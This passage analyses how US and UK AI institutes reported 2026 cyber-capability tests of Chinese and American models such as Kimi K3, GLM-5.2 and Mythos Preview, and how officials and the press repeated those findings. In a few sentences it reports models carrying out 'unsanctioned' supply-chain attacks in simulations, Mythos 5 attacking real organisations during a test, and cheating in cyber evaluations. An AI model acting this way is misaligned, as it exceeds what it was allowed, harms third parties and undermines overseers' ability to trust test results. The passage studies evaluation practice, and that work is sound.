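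- **Building exploits:** On ten tasks that involved attacking real software flaws but had no malicious wording, it never refused.
- **Biology:** It answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and fewer than other Chinese models.

In the summary, CAISI writes that the model "appears potentially more robust" to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. This is heavily hedged, given that no public attack had hijacked the model, though the tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The press release on DeepSeek had used "12 times more likely" without a hedge. Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, CAISI's tests measure only how easy misuse is through prompting.

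CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards (separate programs that screen requests and answers) switched off for the capability tests and on for the security and safeguard tests. Each choice is right for its purpose, but a reader who combines the findings will imagine American models that are both the most capable and the best protected, although nobody had measured both in the same version. The public version of a closed model may refuse much of the hacking work that earned the model its high score.

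### Three months, six months or eight

Other groups also estimated the lag in 2026. Epoch AI used its general capabilities index in May (Epoch AI) and, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, a separate hacking index in October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data on how long a task models can handle. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

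| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | V4, five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, simulated attack on a network | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
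| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general benchmark scores | 93 days |

CAISI compares China with the United States, while the other groups compare open-weight models with closed ones, so their numbers don't really contradict each other. The two comparisons often give similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. So part of what a report on Chinese models describes as a national lag may come from the models being open-weight.

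The two ends of UK AISI's "4 to 7 months" come from different kinds of test, four months from short tasks and seven from simulated networks, so the range is not a margin of error. UK AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also writes that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* put the low end in its headline and the full range below it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) used the full range but called the institute by its old name.

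Whether the gap is narrowing or widening depends on the measure. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. On Epoch AI's general measures, the average gap grew from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

The computing limit that evaluators set can also change the measured lag. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit changes both how capable models look and "how fast the frontier appears to move". If one model needs more tokens than another to do the same work, a fixed limit makes it look further behind than it would to an attacker willing to use more tokens.

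A model can also be only a few months behind the best models and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on UK AISI's short tasks, but in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warned that the GLM-5.2 result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. This helps to explain why the evaluators stopped describing the gap in months when they wrote about Kimi K3.

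### Two sentences about Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Within a day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a strategic problem for the United States. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". It also cites a general ranking in which Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

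A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a different picture of the model's performance in cyber. Its first finding is that Kimi K3 "performs significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". The institutes use "significantly below" three times in the opening list of findings and once later.

The institutes make their other important statement near the end, outside the list. They describe the model as "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

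Both sentences draw on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which raised its average, so the other nine must have reached about step 15 on average. Of the four closed models that had completed the attack before, the best two did so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

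"Significantly below" compares Kimi K3 with its rivals, which matters to someone asking which country is ahead. "Capable of" describes what the model can do at all, which matters more to a small company with poor security. One success in ten attempts is enough to show that something is possible, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker with the weights can keep trying, though each failed attempt in a real network risks detection.

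The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. The institutes give all these caveats straight after the sentence about attacking enterprise systems. "Weakly defended" still slightly overstates the test's difficulty, since nobody was defending the network. The step from one simulated network to "enterprise systems" in general is also larger than the wording suggests, although the adjectives sensibly limit the claim.

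In the other test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score counts milestones on the way to a full attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious milestone, running its own code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This difference is much too large to be chance, so "significantly below" is well supported for this kind of work.

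It is less well supported for hacking in general. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores cover more tasks in more areas. The institutes disclose this and give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin doesn't show whether a model's skill at building exploits is typical of its hacking ability. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57% to 41%) but lower on the capture-the-flag benchmark (66% to 71%). The ranking of these two top American models depends on the benchmark, so Kimi K3's position could also change with more tests.

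The institutes don't name the "most cyber-capable" American models in the text. Those models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The highest score in the GLM-5.2 report was 57%, so the group probably includes newer models, or the setup changed. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two reports, which suggests the setup changed at least somewhat. As before, the American models had their system-level safeguards switched off.

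NIST lists the page as updated on 12 August but doesn't describe the changes. The page now says that completing the simulated attack is "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", while The Decoder had reported that only a small group could do it. The institutes may have changed the sentence, or The Decoder may have misread it.

### Who repeated which sentence

Most of the coverage began with the comparison. The Decoder put the "wide margin" in its headline and quoted the sentence about weakly defended systems later in the article. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post story, has "Significant Gap with US Models" in its title. It also claims that the evaluation "raises concerns about the effectiveness of Kimi K3" in cyberattacks, which treats the model's possible weakness at hacking as the problem. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model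 Restrictions* repeats "significantly below" but keeps the word "preliminary" and the finding that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2. UK AISI's own one-line summary is milder than any of these, using only the word "trails".

TechInformed, by contrast, opened with the completed attack and included the one-in-ten rate and the initial access in the same sentence. It also explained that the later steps are harder than the earlier ones. It concluded that the attempt showed Kimi K3 could finish the attack under test conditions, "not how reliably it could attack corporate networks". This is probably the most accurate account of the result outside the assessment itself.

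According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Lutnick also cited the assessment, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, backed his position on X. Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and that the gap was even wider if one counted unreleased models. Both men seem to have used the assessment as evidence of an American lead, not as a warning about what Kimi K3 could do.

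The assessment supports Sacks on hacking, but it doesn't cover unreleased models or general ability, where the gap looked much smaller. Sacks also presented the American lead as proof that light regulation was working. A week earlier, when Kimi K3 looked like a triumph for China, he had argued that America was "tying itself in knots" with restrictions and that "This is how you lose the AI race", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He drew the same conclusion about regulation whether Kimi K3 looked strong or weak, so the assessment can't have influenced that conclusion much.

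Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, contrasted the assessment with Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. The assessment is fair evidence against parity in hacking, but Moonshot's claim was about general performance. The Decoder suggested that the model's hacking ability and general performance might differ because of how it was trained. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on such outputs would learn little about exploits. The theory fits the scores, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot didn't train the model much for hacking.

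Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, used neither sentence in his letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) instead quoted a third finding, that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. He also wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind", less than the eight months CAISI had published in May. Weak safeguards and a short lag are more useful to someone arguing for more government testing of Chinese models than a finding that the model trails.

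Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August article in Just Security, praises the joint assessment for its speed and calls for using test results to justify restrictions on Chinese models. It claims that CAISI found Party alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Chinese, English and other languages, but CAISI's reports don't support this. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model and relatively uncensored in English, and CAISI published no censorship results for the three models after it. The article also claims that no Chinese model would come close to passing a standard that covered jailbreaks and hijacking, but doesn't mention that none of the public attacks CAISI tried had hijacked GLM-5.2.

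## 2026: what the two governments publish about unreleased models

Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and check CAISI's claims about it. The public can't do this with an unreleased American model, and depends on what the developer and the governments choose to publish. Since the o1 report of December 2024, UK AISI has published findings on a few such models, but CAISI seems to have published no full report on any single American model.

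CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. About five full reports on named models were public by then: the two from 2024 and three on Chinese developers' models. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kind of work, but CAISI evidently kept most of its work private even before the White House intervened in June.

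### UK AISI's posts on American models

According to its list of posts, UK AISI published nothing on an American model tested before release for almost a year after the o1 report. The table lists the main posts on named American models since then.

| Date | Model | Subject or finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, and two older Claude models | Tests of whether the models act as people intend |
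| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Significant improvement" in simulated attacks on networks |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | "One of the strongest models" UK AISI had tested on cyber tasks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | More frequent "unsanctioned" supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |
| October 2026 | Mythos 5 | Why it attempted such an attack during a UK AISI test |

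(A supply-chain attack targets software that other people build into their own products.)

In 2024 the institutes mostly measured how well a model performed the tasks testers gave it. The last two posts describe actions a model took without being told to. "Unsanctioned" is a good word for these actions because it implies nothing about the model's motive. In the Mythos 5 case, the agents acted against real people and organisations, so UK AISI was reporting on a failure of its own test setup as well as on the model. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

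### The Mythos Preview post and the 2024 format

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and initially gave it only to selected organisations to look for security flaws. UK AISI published its results later that month. A public version with extra protections followed in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. People could therefore read the findings weeks before most people could use the model, whereas both 2024 reports came out after the models they evaluated had been released.

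UK AISI's post uses a much lighter format, a single web page covering only cyber, with a link to a paper about the simulated networks. In 2024 the institutes warned that their evaluations couldn't reliably compare models' capabilities. In April UK AISI included no such disclaimer and ranked the models, calling Opus 4.6 "the next best performing model".

UK AISI's caveats are more specific than the general note on the 2024 summary pages that smaller differences may fall within the margins of error. They are also more useful, because they help a reader work out which way a result could be wrong. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real targets would often be harder. UK AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. The model also failed to finish a second simulation,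 "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure isn't good evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

In the best-known result, UK AISI reported that the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five attempts. The text doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error. Because the score is an average success rate, it also isn't comparable with the 2024 Pass@10 scores, which counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

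The post also lacks the 2024 warning that an updated version might give different results, which would have been useful here. In May, UK AISI wrote that it had received a newer checkpoint (a more recent version of the model) and that this one had completed both simulations, so the April finding about Cooling Tower was out of date within weeks. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, another problem that readers of the April post couldn't have known about.

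The other main result is from "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that the institutes later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps ((220 − 96)/7 ≈ 18), not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead therefore comes from the three completed attempts. "Significant improvement" is still a fair description, because a complete takeover matters far more to a victim than a few extra steps.

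UK AISI ended the post with advice, which neither 2024 summary page had. It told organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs, and pointed them to a British government scheme for basic cyber security. This suggests the post was partly a warning to people who run computer networks. A plain statement of what the model can do is more useful to them than a careful comparison with Opus 4.6.

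### Where "weakly defended" came from

UK AISI wrote that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone has already gained access to the network. The assessment of Kimi K3 in July used almost the same words. This wording probably first appeared with Mythos Preview, because no earlier model had finished the simulation and UK AISI would have had little basis for the claim.

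Mythos Preview finished three attempts out of ten and Kimi K3 finished one. The sentence is true of both models as a claim about what is possible, but a reader of both documents might think the institutes had found equal ability. Chance could explain the difference in completed attacks, however, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps, 22 for Mythos Preview and 17 for Kimi K3, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger.

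Journalists handled the sentence in different ways:

- The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* has no mention of a simulation in its headline, though the lack of defenders and monitoring comes up just below.
- CyberScoop kept "at least capable" but reported that the model completed an average of 24 steps in three of the ten simulations. In fact it completed all 32 steps in those three, so the article turned full takeovers into partial ones.
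- Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". UK AISI had written only that it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The last of these is the most serious mistake, because it treats a missing test as a reassuring result. A company with good defences could conclude that it was safe, when UK AISI hadn't tested the model against defences like that.

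The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards and put the two models at a similar level. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the simulations, again with no active defences. UK AISI also thought hacking ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, governments will have to test every strong new model for it, including those never trained to hack.

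### The June order and the pause in American reports

The US government became more secretive about its testing during the same months. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days into his job. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website about CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

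On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

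The order also directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. These three agencies, which don't include CAISI, are also to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, developers may ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to be covered. The NSA will share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

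The 2025 AI Action Plan had used the same two words about publishing evaluations of Chinese models, which let CAISI choose what to tell the public. The new order lets the NSA choose what to tell the company that made the model. In 2024 both institutes shared their findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so a developer could now know less about a government's view of its model than it did then.

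On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". According to Gizmodo's account of the article, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

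The evidence for the pause is decent, but it rests on unnamed sources cited by one newspaper, the Journal. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal that carrying out the President's AI agenda is a "whole-of-government effort". The Journal's report gave the pause a vague end date, while later accounts gave none and made it sound more permanent. Gizmodo wrote "pause" in its article but "stop" in the headline, and Transformer wrote that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, referred to reports that CAISI had been told to "cease" publication.

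### Chinese models after the pause

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and, with UK AISI, its assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Neither CAISI nor the White House seems to have explained how these publications fit with the pause. Officials might have lifted it after a month, or it might never have covered Chinese models.

The second explanation looks more likely, because the reported worry was about powerful American models such as Mythos. CAISI also gets no confidential access from developers of Chinese open-weight models, so it has none to protect. Budd's letter may also have helped. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) is dated 30 June, eight days before the GLM-5.2 report, but CAISI must have started testing GLM-5.2 before then, and the timing could be a coincidence.

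In its July reports, CAISI used Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as reference models for GLM-5.2 and published the two American models' scores for building exploits and for capture-the-flag tasks. The pause was therefore not a complete ban on publishing how well American models can hack. But no July report focused on an American model and covered its safeguards and weaknesses as well as its high scores. CAISI's public reports now include American models mainly as the stronger side of comparisons with Chinese models.

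### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

One reason to keep results secret is to prevent misuse. Officials feared that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons, and attackers can use a published result to decide which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. If the model is unreleased, rival governments can also learn from the result how far American developers have got. Keeping test questions secret is useful too. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the American centre, told FedScoop for *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on those questions without getting better at the underlying skill.

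But that last argument only justifies keeping the test questions secret. UK AISI keeps many of its tasks private and still publishes scores. It had also announced in April that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, so the US government's silence about the same model protected very little. Secrecy is easier to defend in biology, where UK AISI withheld its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for a model that nobody outside the developer knows about.

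Budd argued for publication mostly on grounds of competition. He said that open findings help researchers outside government, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek lets businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". CAISI had tested downloaded models, however, not DeepSeek's own platform. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed against theft and sabotage by foreign states, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". CAISI could meet much of that request by publishing only on Chinese models.

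Accountability is a better argument for publication. In 2024 a test result had no official consequences, because the institutes refused to judge whether a model was fit for release. Under the June order, the NSA will use the classified test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to heise online, a developer that has joined the voluntary framework would break its commitment by simply releasing such a model. If a test can contribute to a decision like that, it matters a great deal whether the evaluators wrote that a model "may" help an attacker or that it does help one, and how large their margin of error was.

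Outsiders can't check any of this, including remarks about classified results, while the texts are secret. With DeepSeek, anyone could compare Lutnick's remarks with CAISI's published scores and see where he went further than the evaluators.

### "Artificial intelligence" becomes "SI"

American agencies have also changed the vocabulary of the documents they still publish. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". It covers websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's reason, which is that the new term better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

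CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) soon afterwards. The new name was in use by mid-October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The centre's duties hardly changed. The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely follows the 2025 list that the nonprofit SSTI reproduced, with "SI" in place of "AI". The same page still lists the GLM-5.2 assessment under the name CAISI.

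The order defines super intelligence (SI) as whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals set by people. Under this definition, DeepSeek's R1, which solved 17% of the Cybench tasks, counts as SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

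Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for something that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every area. A technical text that uses the word for all AI can no longer use it to distinguish such systems. Its sentences are also easy to misread when quoted without the definition. For example, one of CAISSI's duties is to assess the capabilities of "adversary SI systems", and a newspaper reader could reasonably conclude that China has built machines smarter than any human.

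The change also makes documents harder to trace. In August, NIST was still asking for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), whose document number also contains "AI". In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) used the new term for a workshop held in May, more than four months before the order. A week later, NIST (2026) announced a draft glossary of attacks on "SI systems" and described its terminology as consistent with the research literature. Researchers overwhelmingly call the systems AI, though the glossary's names for the attacks may match the literature.

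None of this changes a measurement, and a reader who knows about the order can read "SI" as "AI". According to Stanciuc, four of the six technology companies whose leaders signed a page of the order had testing agreements with the centre. These companies have an obvious interest in a grander name for their products, but an evaluator needs a name that doesn't suggest a result before the test begins.

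### Official guidance on stating results

Both governments have meanwhile been working on how evaluators should report their findings. An international network of government institutes met in Seoul, and in July 2026 UK AISI published a post on the network's view of best practice and the remaining open questions. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and is inviting comments on the draft until 22 February.

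Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. The direct way to measure it is to have some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. US AISI had recommended studies like this in the Claude report two years earlier.

"Uplift" is already used more loosely. In October, Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. These results are useful, but they measure accuracy and willingness to answer rather than uplift. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer or have found it in a textbook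 anyway.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, which was open for comment until March 2026, is more relevant to the comparisons in the institutes' own reports. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion publication, which ExecutiveGov summarises, distinguishes a model's score on the tasks in a benchmark from the score it would get on the wider range of tasks they represent. The two need different calculations. The only uncertainty in the benchmark score is chance variation from one attempt to the next. The wider score also depends on which tasks were chosen, and with a small benchmark that choice usually adds more uncertainty than chance variation does.

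The companion publication also highlights a type of statistical model closely related to the one CAISI used to place DeepSeek V4 eight months behind. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that task difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the results. This can measure uncertainty more precisely than a plain average, but only if the assumptions are about right. A bell curve might fit Cybench rather badly, because the new Sonnet solved eight of the tasks every time and never solved 27 others.

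The draft's simplest recommendations are to give a standard error or confidence interval and to keep claims within the benchmark's scope. The November 2024 summary page did neither when it reported, under AI development, "an average score of 57% improvement" for the new Sonnet against 48% for the best reference model. The old Sonnet's task scores actually average 46%, which makes the lead 11 points, with a standard error of about eight. With only nine tasks, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors, or 18 points, on either side of that lead.

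A sentence that followed the draft might therefore read, "On nine machine-learning tasks, the new Sonnet made 57% of the possible improvement and the old Sonnet 46%, a difference of 11 points (95% confidence interval −7 to 29)." This is hardly longer than the original, and the confidence interval shows that the old model might be better.
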